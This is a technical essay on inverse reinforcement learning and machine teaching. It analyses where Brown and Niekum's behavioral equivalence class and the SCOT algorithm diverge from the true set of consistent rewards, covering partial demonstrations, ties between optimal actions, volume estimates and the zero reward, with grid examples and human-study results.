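An observer seldom sees what an agent would do in every state. A recording usually covers a few routes, and a test question like the one about cell 2 covers a single action. Brown and Niekum extend the behavioral equivalence class to these cases by keeping only the inequalities for the states and actions the teacher showed. The resulting cone is easy to compute, and a teacher can use it to plan a lesson, but it isn't always the same as the set of rewards that fit the demonstration.

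### The rows of the demonstrated actions

Let D be a set of demonstrated pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the teacher took there. Brown and Niekum's corollary defines the class of D, given the teacher's policy π, as

BEC(D | π) = {w : w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a) in D and every action b}.

The counts μ are those of the teacher's policy, as in the theorem for whole policies. The only difference is that states missing from D contribute no rows. BEC(D | π) therefore contains BEC(π), and adding a demonstration either shrinks BEC(D | π) or leaves it unchanged.

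In the six-cell grid, suppose the teacher starts in cell 5 and follows the detour policy through cells 4 and 3 to cell 0. The three cells on the way contribute nine rows. Eight of them point along (−1, 0), and the ninth, for moving up from cell 4, points along (1, −1). Together they give

w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0.

Neither color is rewarding, and grey is no better than white. The two could still be equally bad, so a learner can't tell that the teacher would take a long detour to avoid the grey cell. If the teacher starts in cell 2 instead, the demonstration adds the row (2.539, −1), and the cone is the whole class. (In this part of their appendix, Brown and Niekum write w₁ and w₂ for the weights they elsewhere call w₀ and w₁.)

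The definition uses more information than the demonstration contains. To compute the row for moving up from cell 5, we need to know what the agent would do after arriving in cell 2, and a run that starts in cell 5 doesn't show that. The teacher can supply this continuation, but a learner who is considering other rewards has no reason to assume the same one.

### One decision seen, one unseen

A problem with two decisions is enough to show the difference. It is easy to check by hand and isn't one of Brown and Niekum's examples.

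An agent can stop or enter. Stopping ends the run with feature counts (0, 0). Entering leads to a choice between c, with counts (1, 0), and d, with counts (0, 1). The reward weights on the two features are w_c and w_d. Discounting would scale the counts for c and d by the same factor and leave every inequality unchanged, so we can ignore it.

Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 1), so the best plan is to enter and take c. A learner sees only the first action, "enter". Under the teacher's policy, entering leads to c, so the constraint vector is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), and the corollary gives w_c ≥ 0.

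But entering is optimal whenever at least one of the two options inside is no worse than stopping. The weights that fit the observation are those with

max(w_c, w_d) ≥ 0.

The weights (−1, 1) belong to this set because an agent with these weights enters, as the teacher did, and then takes d. The corollary wrongly excludes them because it assumes that the agent would go on to c. The true set fills three quarters of the plane, whereas the corollary gives only a half-plane. The true set also isn't convex, since it contains (1, −2) and (−2, 1) but not their average, (−0.5, −0.5), so no list of linear inequalities can describe it.

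Now let the teacher's weights be (−1, −2). The teacher stops, but would take c if it were inside. A learner who sees only "stop" gets the constraint vector (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0), which means w_c ≤ 0. But stopping is optimal only if entering to take d isn't worthwhile either, so the true set also requires w_d ≤ 0. This time the corollary wrongly admits (−1, 1), since an agent with those weights would enter, take d and earn 1.

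Both errors have the same source. Under weights w, the best an agent can do after taking action a in state s is

Q*(s, a) = the largest value of w·μ^π′(s, a) over all policies π′,

where μ^π′ stands for the counts under π′. The action a is optimal if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every b. The corollary replaces the best continuation on both sides with the teacher's. On the left, this can make the demonstrated action look worse than it is and exclude weights that fit. On the right, it can make the alternatives look worse than they are and admit weights that don't fit. For weights in BEC(π), the teacher's continuation is the best one, so neither error can occur there.

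Both errors occur in the six-cell grid when the learner sees only one action. The cones of the six behaviors tile the plane, so we can find the true sets by checking which behaviors allow the action.

| Action seen | Inequalities from the corollary | Weights under which the action is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | The same |
| Cell 2, down | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | w₁ ≤ w₀, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
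| Cell 3, up | w₀ ≤ 0 | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0 |
| Cell 4, left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | w₁ ≤ w₀ |
| Cell 5, left | w₀ ≤ 0 | All weights |

Moving left from cell 5 gives no information about the reward weights, because cell 4 is as good a next step as any whether the agent wants to leave, reach the grey cell or stay on white cells forever. The corollary still excludes weights that make white cells rewarding, because it assumes that the agent is heading for the exit. At cell 3, the corollary's constraint is too loose. It allows the weights (−1, 1), but an agent with those weights would go right, enter the grey cell and stay there, which is worth 6.2, while going up to the exit is worth −1.9.

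### When the two sets agree

If the demonstrations cover every state in which the agent has a choice, the learner knows the whole policy, and the theorem for whole policies applies. In the problem with two decisions, seeing both "enter" and "c" gives w_c ≥ 0 and w_c ≥ w_d, which hold for exactly the weights that fit. Unseen states also don't matter if the agent cannot reach them from the demonstrated ones.

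The gap also closes when the environment is deterministic, the learner sees a whole run from start to finish, and we compare that run with every alternative. The learner can add up the features along the run, with no need to guess how it continues. If μ(ξ) stands for the counts of the run ξ, the weights that fit are those with

w·(μ(ξ) − μ(ξ′)) ≥ 0 for every other run ξ′ from the same starting state.

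This is again an intersection of half-spaces. The run must be compared with every alternative. Although "stop" is already a complete run, the corollary compares it only with entering and taking c, so it misses the inequality w_d ≤ 0, which comes from the comparison with d.

For complete runs in a deterministic environment, the corollary's only possible error is therefore to include weights under which the run is not optimal. An optimal run is at least as good as any plan that departs from it once and then follows the teacher's policy, so all weights that make the run optimal satisfy every row. In the grid, the runs from cells 2 and 5 give the correct sets. The run from cell 3 still doesn't produce the constraint w₁ ≤ 0, so its set is too large.

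If transitions are random, a single run shows only one of the trajectories the policy could have produced. The learner then needs the expert's action in every state the expert might reach, and the start-state set of Lazzati and colleagues is the right one to use. As they point out, at least one reward always fits such data, such as one that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others, though the available features may not be able to express it.

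The number of alternative runs can grow exponentially with their length, but we can test a candidate reward without listing them. We solve the decision problem under that reward, and the reward fits if the demonstration achieves the best possible return. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use the gap between the expert's return and the best possible return as a graded measure, where a smaller gap means the reward is more compatible with the expert. In the problem with two decisions, "stop" falls short by 1 under the weights (−1, 1), but only by 0.1 under (−1, 0.1). The paper proves that learning the whole set of consistent rewards is inefficient in large state spaces, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In the same linear setting, however, the amount of data needed to classify candidate rewards depends on the number of features and not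 on the number of states.

### SCOT and the half-space assumption

Brown and Niekum developed the corollary for Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), the teaching algorithm they tested on 81-cell grids. After removing the redundant rows, SCOT runs the teacher's policy from each starting state to get candidate demonstrations, and uses the corollary to find the rows each one contributes. It then repeatedly chooses the candidate that covers the most uncovered rows, until all are covered.

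The cone of the chosen demonstrations then equals the teacher's class. Brown and Niekum state that the number of demonstrations is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" of the minimum. This factor, about 63 percent, normally describes how many rows a fixed number of demonstrations covers. If the smallest set that covers every row has n demonstrations, the first n that the greedy method picks cover at least 63 percent of the rows. The standard guarantee for covering all r rows is that the greedy method needs at most 1 + ln r times the minimum number of demonstrations, or about four times the minimum for 20 rows.

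A lesson also has to work for the learner, and for this Brown and Niekum rely on what they call the "halfspace assumption". It says that a learner who receives the pair (s, a) will require Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every action b. They prove that three common kinds of inverse reinforcement learning satisfy it if the learner treats demonstrations as free of errors. Bayesian methods, for example, score a candidate reward by multiplying together, for all demonstrated pairs, the terms

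exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b)),

where α expresses how much the learner trusts the demonstrator. As α grows, the score approaches zero for every reward under which some other action would have been strictly better.

The proof computes Q* from the candidate reward, using the best continuation under that reward. A learner that does the same keeps all the weights that fit the demonstrations, and this set may differ from the corollary's cone. Despite its name, the assumption doesn't always describe half-spaces. For example, the condition max(w_c, w_d) ≥ 0 does not define one. SCOT instead counts rows that use the teacher's continuation. The two conditions are equivalent for weights in the teacher's class, but not for all other weights the learner might consider.

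This can make a lesson too short, like the one-question test for the six-cell grid. If each demonstration is a single action, SCOT stops after "down" from cell 2, which doesn't rule out the weights (1, 0). A learner that chose those weights would walk on white cells forever. Under a teacher's weights of (−1, −4), this gives a return of −10 from cell 2, compared with −4.1 for going to the exit.

A complete run from cell 2 solves the problem, because its last action, going up from cell 3, rules out positive weights. More generally, complete runs in a deterministic environment always make SCOT's lesson sufficient. The learner's set then lies inside the cone of the demonstrations, which SCOT has made equal to the teacher's class. The teacher's class always lies inside the learner's set, so all three are equal. The lesson may be longer than necessary, because the learner can rule out some weights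 that the corollary's rows admit.

The gap may matter less in practice than the small grid suggests. The lessons in the 81-cell grids also consisted of single actions, yet the learner made few mistakes, probably because the actions in each lesson together ruled out most of the misleading continuations.

A learner who knows that the teacher chose the examples deliberately can also learn from what the teacher left out. Brown and Niekum's method, BIO-IRL, gives a candidate reward a lower score if a teacher with that reward could have given a much more informative lesson of the same length. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a chain of orange, white and black states. From a single demonstration, BIO-IRL infers that orange and black are probably equally good and both better than white. If black were best, a good teacher would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the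 right. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns equal probability to all rewards that fit the demonstration.

### Comparing a demonstration with what the learner expects

People may not compare a demonstration with every single-action deviation. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes comparing it with what the learner currently expects. Suppose the learner believes that the weights are v, and let π_v be an optimal policy for v. A demonstration that starts in state s then gives the inequality

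w·(μ^π(s) − μ^π_v(s)) ≥ 0,

where π is the demonstrator's policy. The whole expected behavior takes the place of a deviation followed by a return to the demonstrator's policy.

The paper's example is a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. A person can infer that mud is at least as bad as two steps, but may expect the robot to take four extra steps around a larger obstacle. The robot would instead drive through the mud, because mud is only as bad as three steps. Showing this gives the person an upper limit on how bad mud is. Single-action deviations leave out the full four-step detour but include routes that first avoid the mud and then go through it, which make little sense under any reward in this task.

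In the problem with two decisions, the new comparison gives the inequality that the corollary does not include. A learner with the weights (−1, 1) expects the teacher to enter and take d. When the teacher stops instead, the comparison gives (0, 0) − (0, 1) = (0, −1), so w_d ≤ 0. According to the paper, deviations of several actions often yield only redundant constraints, but this constraint is necessary.

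With complete runs in a deterministic environment, every inequality of this kind is correct because it compares two complete plans. Each belief yields only one inequality, so the teacher samples many beliefs that the learner might hold and combines the resulting inequalities. If the sampling could continue until no remaining belief predicted a better plan than the demonstrated one, the result would be the true set. A limited sample may miss some inequalities.

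### Studies with people

Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether demonstrations that are informative according to the corollary also help people. They ran two online studies with 162 participants in total. The participants watched an agent in three simple grid games, such as delivering a package while avoiding mud, and then predicted its best route in six new layouts of each game. Abstract shapes and colors replaced the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge of those objects.

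The first study had 54 participants, who saw two or three demonstrations per game. One group saw the demonstrations that SCOT selected, and the other two saw the same number of medium-information or low-information demonstrations. The SCOT group predicted 61 percent of the routes correctly, compared with 65 percent for the medium-information group and 67 percent for the low-information group, but the differences were not statistically significant. The more information the demonstrations contained by the corollary's measure, the less informative participants rated them.

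The continuation problem is probably not the main reason for this result, because participants saw complete runs in deterministic games. Lee and colleagues suggest that people had trouble taking in so much information from so few examples, and that they may not have considered the single-action deviations that define the rows. In the second study, 108 participants saw five demonstrations per game. They solved 45 percent of the hard tests after seeing visually simple demonstrations arranged to make patterns easy to spot, and 31 percent after seeing cluttered ones that differed more from each other. Ordering the demonstrations from easy to difficult worked no better overall than the reverse.

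The size of a demonstration's class was more useful for predicting test difficulty. If many weights lead to the correct route, a person can predict that route with only a rough idea of the reward. Participants in the two studies correctly answered 89 percent of the tests with large classes, 68 percent of those with medium classes, and 36 percent of those with small classes.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then tested the comparison with learners' expectations on 216 participants. Half saw demonstrations chosen with this method, and half saw demonstrations chosen with single-action deviations. Both sets left the same final range of possible weights. The two groups did not differ significantly overall. Participants taught with the new method scored higher on hard tests (44 versus 37 percent) but lower on easy tests (83 versus 90 percent), and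 they found it more mentally demanding. One possible reason is that the first demonstrations were already too far from what people expected.

A fixed lesson can't respond to such difficulties, so *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* adds tests during the lesson and updates its model of the learner after each answer. A wrong answer yields an inequality of the same form, with the learner's route as the alternative to the correct one. Because people forget things and contradict themselves, the model makes beliefs that violate an inequality less likely instead of discarding them, and more so the further they lie from the boundary.

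The study had 206 participants and two games. One group saw only demonstrations, a second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third received additional demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. The researchers measured how much less reward participants' predicted routes earned than the best routes. This loss averaged 0.42 in the first group and 0.24 in the third, a reduction of 43 percent. The second group's loss of 0.29 did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder game, and participants in the third group didn't feel that they understood the agent better. All three groups had lessons based on learners' expectations, so the result is evidence for testing and feedback but not for the choice of inequality.

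Another way to use the same inequality is to show people the wrong route instead of having them imagine it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, built such examples from common mistakes in the earlier closed-loop study. A typical one was a route through mud that made sense only if the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. The 39 participants either predicted routes as before, predicted routes and explained their predictions, or explained and corrected a wrong route. They all took a test immediately, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

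The teaching method had no significant effect on either test. On average, the two groups that gave explanations answered more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, while the control group answered fewer, but this difference wasn't significant either. The groups had only 12 to 14 members at the start, and Narayan estimates that detecting an effect would take at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

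The explanations also gave some evidence that people reason about trade-offs. Of the 25 participants who had to explain themselves, 15 mostly talked about the costs and rewards of features, and only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about costs and rewards generally did best on the tests. This way of thinking may have helped them, or people who already understood the game may have found its trade-offs easier to describe.

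## Ties between optimal actions

The weights (−1, −2.539) lie on the slanted edge of the six-cell grid's wedge, so both routes from cell 2 have the same value. The detour earns −4.0951, and the short route earns −1 − 0.9 × 2.539 − 0.81 = −4.0951. An agent can always take the detour, always cut through the grey cell, or sometimes do one and sometimes the other. All three policies are optimal, but they have different behavioral equivalence classes.

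### How a tie removes a dimension

Suppose a teacher starts in cell 2 twice, moving down the first time and left the second. Moving down implies 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, and moving left implies −2.539w₀ + w₁ ≥ 0. Together they give w₁ = 2.539w₀. Since the class also requires w₀ ≤ 0, it is a single ray from the origin through (−1, −2.539). A learner that knows the whole policy can therefore determine the weights up to scale.

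In general, if a policy uses both a and b in state s, its class satisfies

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) = 0.

With k features, this equation confines the weights to a subspace of k − 1 dimensions, unless the two lists of counts are equal. Several ties together confine the weights to a subspace of k − rank(E) dimensions, where E is the matrix whose rows are the ties' constraint vectors.

When the counts are equal, the equation is 0 = 0, so the tie doesn't constrain the weights. For example, an agent that stays on white cells forever can visit them in any order, and its class is still a full wedge. These ties come from the layout. A tie that removes a dimension depends on the exact weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range almost never produce one.

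Hand-written weights often produce ties between optimal actions. In one of Cakmak and Lopes's navigation tasks, two kinds of terrain had the same weight, and their algorithm started its demonstration at the furthest point from which both paths to the goal were equally long. In another, two goals were worth the same, and the best starting points were near the midpoint between them. An algorithm that searches for informative demonstrations therefore tends to find ties.

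A class can also be flat when the policy never uses two actions in the same state. Suppose an agent in the six-cell grid goes left from cell 4 through white cell 3, but goes up from cell 5 through cell 2 and the grey cell. The choice at cell 4 requires w₀ ≥ w₁, and the choice at cell 5 requires w₁ ≥ w₀. The policy is therefore optimal only when both colors are equally bad, and its class is the ray through (−1, −1). It breaks the resulting ties inconsistently, favoring a different color in each cell. Brown and Niekum mention deterministic teaching policies as a possible remedy for ties, but these remove opposite inequalities only within a state, not across states.

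### Choosing a class for teaching, learning and testing

The class of the detour policy is the whole wedge, and the true weights, (−1, −2.539), lie on its edge. The class of the policy that takes the short route from cell 2 is the neighboring wedge, which shares that edge. A policy that mixes the two, with any probabilities above zero, is optimal only when both are, so its class is the intersection of the two wedges, which is the shared edge.

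Brown and Niekum assume that a stochastic optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions. Their theorem lists inequalities for every optimal action, so it gives the thin class, in which those actions stay tied. This is too small for a deterministic policy that breaks a tie, because their definition of the behavioral equivalence class gives the whole wedge of weights under which that policy is optimal.

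If the learner will act only in this grid, the larger class is enough. Any weights inside the wedge lead to the detour, so the teacher loses nothing. But a learner that has seen only the detour may conclude that grey is a hundred times as bad as white, and take very long routes to avoid it in another layout. Showing both routes prevents this but requires an extra demonstration.

A learner that sees one action in a state should not assume that the others are worse, because the demonstrator may have broken a tie. If it sees two different actions in the same state, it can infer that they are equally good, but only if it assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. For example, if the true weights are (−1, −4) and the demonstrator once goes left from cell 2 by mistake, the learner would infer w₁ = 2.539w₀, which rules out the true weights.

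Neither class suits a tester with the weights (−1, −2.539), who doesn't mind which route an agent takes. The wedge excludes (−1, −2), under which the agent takes the short route. The ray excludes those weights and also (−1, −4), under which the agent takes the detour. All weights with w₁ < w₀ < 0 lead to acceptable behavior, so a good test would accept all of them. It has to use strict inequalities to compare acceptable actions with unacceptable ones, and leave out comparisons between acceptable actions.

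It isn't enough to delete the rows that compare tied actions. Larian and colleagues compute reward regions for 200 small grids from pairs of one optimal and one non-optimal action, so their lists contain no comparisons between tied actions. Applied to the six-cell grid with the detour policy's counts, this method gives

3.195w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀.

This region contains (−1, −2) but not (−1, −4). Its lower limit comes from requiring the short route to be at least as good as bumping into the edge once and then taking the detour. If the program that finds the optimal policy chooses the short route instead, the counts change and the region becomes 9.1w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 1.81w₀. How the program breaks a tie therefore affects which rewards appear to fit, even though the comparison between the tied actions is no longer on the list.

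### Why volume is a poor measure of uncertainty

Cakmak and Lopes estimate the volume that a set of demonstrations leaves by drawing N weight vectors at random from a hypercube and computing the fraction that satisfies every inequality. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this fraction the most, until it is below a chosen threshold.

A flat set has zero volume, so a random point has zero probability of landing in it. A single tie that flattens the set therefore makes the estimate zero, whatever N is. With two features, zero is a reasonable estimate because only the scale of the reward is still unknown. With eight features, the set can still have seven dimensions, and the learner may have almost no information about how most of the features compare.

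Brown and Niekum give an example in a grid with red and grey cells. The volume method reported zero uncertainty and stopped, although its demonstrations gave no evidence about which color was better and did not show what to do from the starting state in the upper right corner. The method tends to make such mistakes because, once it has shown one of two tied actions, no other demonstration can reduce the volume more than showing the second action from the same state.

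One could measure each set in its own dimension, as Lazzati and Metelli do in their definition of volume. This gives the flat set a positive size, but a seven-dimensional volume can't be compared with an eight-dimensional one, just as a length can't be compared with an area. A ranking would have to compare dimensions first, then compare volumes only between sets of equal dimension.

Even without ties, volume is only loosely related to how well a learner will act. The rewards in a large set may all lead to the right policy, while those in a small set may lead to different policies. Brown and Niekum point out that the volume threshold for stopping needs careful tuning for every problem. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the learner may act badly.

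Larian and colleagues still compare kinds of feedback by volume, which they estimate from a dense grid of points on a disk of two-dimensional weight vectors. They prove that unlimited comparisons between trajectories leave strictly less volume than unlimited demonstrations, assuming that the comparisons remove a region of positive volume. This assumption fails when a tie in the demonstrations has already reduced the volume to zero, as happens when they include both routes from cell 2.

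### How much of the error comes from ties

The table gives Brown and Niekum's results for the volume method and SCOT on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. To avoid tuning a threshold, they stopped the volume method when no further demonstration reduced its estimate. The loss is the return the learner gives up, measured by the teacher's reward.

| Method | State-action pairs shown | Loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
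|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.965 |

With ten million samples, the volume method took almost three hours and chose about half as many pairs as SCOT. The volume method's learner did much worse than one that saw 17.7 randomly chosen pairs. The method's main fault here was stopping too early, which either ties or sampling errors can cause.

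The first four rows show the effect of sampling. More samples help, but slowly, so ties are not the only problem, since a tie gives zero volume at any sample size. If each demonstration halves the remaining volume, 10,000 points allow about 13 halvings before only one point is left, and ten million allow about 23. In practice, the method can stop even sooner, because a demonstration that cuts off a small piece of the cone may not remove any sampled points.

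Brown and Niekum also tested a deterministic teaching policy, which prevents the teacher from showing two actions in the same state. They used 6×6 grids, six-step demonstrations and a million samples. With 10 or more features, the volume method still chose too few demonstrations. The number it chose leveled off and then fell slightly as they added features, while the number SCOT chose kept rising. These failures are therefore mostly due to sampling, although inconsistent tie-breaking could have contributed.

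The experiments differ in grid size, number of features and demonstration length, so they can't show how much of the 0.555 loss is due to each cause. But the deterministic test shows that removing ties would not have been enough in high dimensions.

Better sampling doesn't remove the problem of ties either. *volesti* (2020) presents an R package that estimates volumes in high dimensions with random walks, which should greatly reduce the sampling error, but the correct volume of a flat set is still zero. Random walks also have trouble moving inside such a set. *PolytopeWalk* (Sun and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a two-dimensional square in five-dimensional space. A sampler that proposes steps in all five dimensions will always step off the square, so it rejects every proposal. The paper's library first reduces the problem to the set's true dimension.

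SCOT doesn't use volumes, but ties can cause trouble there too. It runs a policy only a fixed number of times from each starting state, so it can miss a tied action if the policy chooses among them at random. If only one starting state leads to a tie, and the policy chooses each of two actions half the time, five runs have a 1 in 16 chance of showing only one of them. The list of required inequalities would then contain a row that no candidate covers, and the published loop would never end. A program can avoid this by generating a run for each tied action.

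### When a minimal list is not unique

A cone has only one minimal list of inequalities, apart from the order and lengths of the rows, unless it also has equalities. In that case it has infinitely many, as Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi point out for polyhedra in general in *On Canonical Representations of Convex Polyhedra*.

Suppose a list of constraints contains the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first weight must be zero. Adding either (0, 1) or (5, 1) then requires the second weight to be at least zero, because the 5 multiplies a weight of zero. Both rows therefore give the same ray. But they are almost 79 degrees apart, so a program that compares directions will treat them as different constraints.

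SCOT matches rows in this way. If the redundancy test keeps (0, 1), SCOT doesn't count a demonstration that provides only (5, 1) as covering that row, even when the lesson already includes the equality. SCOT may then add a demonstration that the learner doesn't need. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL scores the similarity of two rows as 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between them, so this pair would score only 0.56 although the two rows have the same effect. The algorithm of Larian and colleagues also counts covered constraints by direction, across several environments.

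The remedy is to find all the equalities before removing redundant rows, as Avis and Jordan's program does:

1. Delete zero rows and scale the others to unit length. Then maximize t subject to a·w ≥ t for every row a, with every weight between −1 and 1. If the maximum is positive, some weights satisfy every row strictly, so there are no equalities.
2. If the maximum is zero, take each row a in turn and maximize a·w subject to all the rows and the same limits on the weights. If the maximum is zero, the row is an equality.
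3. Find a basis for the subspace that satisfies all the equalities, and project the remaining rows onto it.
4. Delete rows that have become zero, scale the others again, merge duplicates, and run the usual redundancy test.

Step 2 also finds equalities that don't come from a pair of opposite rows. For example, w₁ ≥ w₂, w₂ ≥ w₃ and w₃ ≥ w₁ together make all three weights equal, although no two of these inequalities are opposites.

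In the example with (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the subspace is the vertical axis. Projecting (5, 1) onto it gives (0, 1), so the two alternative lists become identical. For the mixed policy in the six-cell grid, the subspace is the line through (1, 2.539), so the weights are w = z(1, 2.539). The rows (−1, 0), (1, −1) and (0.1, −1) all reduce to z ≤ 0, so the final description has one equality and one inequality.

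Avis and colleagues state that the list is unique if it has no redundant rows and every remaining inequality lies in the subspace parallel to the set. They also allow projection onto certain coordinate subspaces, which keeps more entries at zero. This can make constraints on reward weights easier to read, because each one involves fewer features. A program must use the same subspace for all the lists it compares.

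After step 3, volume estimates are meaningful again because the set has an interior in its own subspace. They still shouldn't be the only measure of progress, since two demonstrations may leave sets of different dimensions.

### Near-ties and rounding

A computer usually stores 2.539 with a small rounding error, so the computed total rewards of two equally good routes may differ in the last digit. If a program requires exact equality, this error determines whether it identifies the detour, the short route or both as optimal. Small changes in the code, such as adding the rewards in a different order, can then change the class.

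The usual solution is to treat two actions as tied if their values differ by less than some tolerance. But too wide a tolerance creates false equalities. With the weights (−1, −2.54), the detour is worth −4.0951 and the short route −4.096, a difference of 0.0009. If the tolerance is 0.001, the program records a tie and imposes w₁ = 2.539w₀, which excludes the true weights.

The tolerance also has to allow for errors in the values. Value iteration, a standard method for finding optimal policies, updates its value estimates in repeated rounds. If it stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, the values can still be off by up to 0.009 when γ = 0.9. Solving the linear equations for the expected feature counts is usually much more accurate. Differences in value also grow with the length of the weight vector, so a fixed tolerance only makes sense after scaling the weights to a standard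 length.

Rounding can also make a true equality fail. Suppose a program computes the two opposite rows separately and gets (2.539, −1) and (−c, 1), where c should be 2.539. If c is slightly too large, the class becomes a very thin wedge, and if it is slightly too small, only the zero reward remains. An error in the seventh decimal place is enough to cause either. It is safer to compute the row once and mark it as an equality than to rely on two inequalities meeting exactly.

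Exact arithmetic removes these errors if the weights are also known fractions. With γ = 9/10 and weights of −1 and −2539/1000, both routes are worth exactly −40951/10000. Exact arithmetic doesn't help much with weights learned from data, which will almost never produce an exact tie even if the demonstrator was indifferent.

The tolerance for imposing equalities on the weights should be only as large as the numerical error, because a false equality can rule out the true reward. A program can use a wider tolerance for accepting behavior. If every action an agent takes is within 0.001 of the best one, its total loss is at most 0.001/(1 − γ), or 0.01 when γ = 0.9.

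## The zero reward and other rewards on the boundary

An agent whose weights satisfy every inequality of a policy's class can still behave badly. If every weight is zero, every policy earns zero from every state, so every policy is optimal. Zero weights also satisfy every inequality, because a·0 = 0 for any constraint vector a, so the zero reward belongs to the class of every policy. In the six-cell grid, an agent with zero weights could walk from cell 2 into the grey cell and stay there forever. Under true weights of (−1, −4), this behavior is worth −37, while the detour to the exit is worth −4.0951.

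### When zero is the only reward that fits

The zero reward always satisfies the inequalities, so a program that searches for any weights satisfying them finds a solution for any policy. For the same reason, as Brown and colleagues point out, assuming that an agent is rational for some reward doesn't rule out any policy. We therefore have to check whether a nonzero reward fits.

Sometimes only the zero reward makes a behavior optimal. Suppose an agent in the grid exits from cell 3, moves left from cells 4 and 5, and bumps into the edge forever in both cell 2 and the grey cell. Exiting from cell 3 requires w₀ ≤ 0, and never leaving cell 2 for the exit requires w₀ ≥ 0. Staying in the grey cell then requires w₁ ≥ 0, and not moving there from cell 2 requires w₁ ≤ 0, so only (0, 0) is left. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a general condition under which this happens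 with rewards that are linear in known features.

Komanduru and Honorio describe the possibilities geometrically, using the convex hull of the nonzero constraint vectors. This is the smallest convex shape that contains them when plotted as points.

- If the origin is outside the hull, some reward satisfies every inequality strictly. This is the case for the detour policy.
- If the origin is on the hull's boundary, some nonzero reward makes the policy optimal, but always with at least one tie.
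- If the origin is in the hull's interior, only the zero reward fits.

Constant rewards are trivial in tasks that never end, because adding a constant to the reward changes no comparison between policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) lists them among the trivial solutions, along with zero. In the grid, however, the constant reward (−1, −1) is meaningful because it makes the agent take a shortest path to the exit, and it isn't in the detour policy's class.

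### Ng and Russell's program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* deals with the zero reward by choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The choice is a linear program:

maximize Σ_s min_b w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to all the inequalities of the class and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state.

In each state, the minimum runs over the actions b that the policy doesn't take. It is the least return the agent would lose by taking one of them. (The original version leaves out a factor of γ, which only rescales λ.) The penalty λ favors small rewards, especially rewards that are zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the aim is a simpler reward function, as with regularization in other kinds of machine learning.

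The limit R_max is necessary because doubling a reward doubles its score, so a reward with a positive score could otherwise grow without limit. R_max has no other effect, and Zhu and colleagues note that it can be any positive number. The penalty is harder to set. They show that the best reward is zero again when λ is above a certain threshold, and their software searches for a value just below it.

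When we solve the program for the grid, with one weight for each color and R_max = 1, the solution depends on λ.

| Penalty λ | Weights chosen | Position in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | (−0.394, −1) | On the slanted edge |
| Between 0.29 and 0.53 | (−0.313, −1) | Inside |
| Above 0.53 | (0, 0) | At the tip |

With a small penalty or none, the program returns weights under which the detour and the short route from cell 2 are equally good, because its objective adds up the margins. Making white cells worse by one unit raises the margins in the other four cells by 3.73 in total and lowers the margin in cell 2 by 2.29. The program therefore lowers the reward of white cells until the margin in cell 2 reaches zero, the smallest value the constraint allows.

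An experiment by Zhu and colleagues may show the same effect on a larger scale. They gave the program a complete optimal policy for a 16×16 grid, and the optimal policy they computed from the recovered reward matched it in 94 percent of states. The program's constraints make the original policy optimal under the recovered reward, so the mismatches should come from ties or numerical error. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the 94 percent figure measures matching actions rather than lost return.

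### Does every non-constant reward in the class work?

Brown and Niekum state in Proposition 1 that a learner incurs no loss by using any weights from the teacher's class, as long as the resulting reward is not constant. If this were true, a learner could use the edge reward above without loss.

The six-cell grid is a counterexample. The weights (0, −1) satisfy both of the class's inequalities, since −w₀ = 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ = 1. The reward isn't constant, because it is 0 on white cells and −1 on the grey one. But an agent with these weights is penalized only for entering grey, so wandering on white cells forever is as good for it as going to the exit. If the true weights are (−1, −4), wandering from cell 2 is worth −10 and the detour is worth −4.0951, so wandering loses 5.9049.

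Brown and Niekum say that the proposition follows directly from the definition of the class. The definition requires the teacher's policy to be optimal under the learner's weights. For the loss to be zero, the learner's policy has to be optimal under the teacher's weights, which is a different condition. The two conditions coincide if the learner's weights have only one optimal policy.

The claim still fails under the paper's convention that an agent chooses among its optimal actions with equal probability. Such an agent with the weights (0, −1) eventually reaches the exit by chance, but starting from cell 2 it loses about 4.68 on average.

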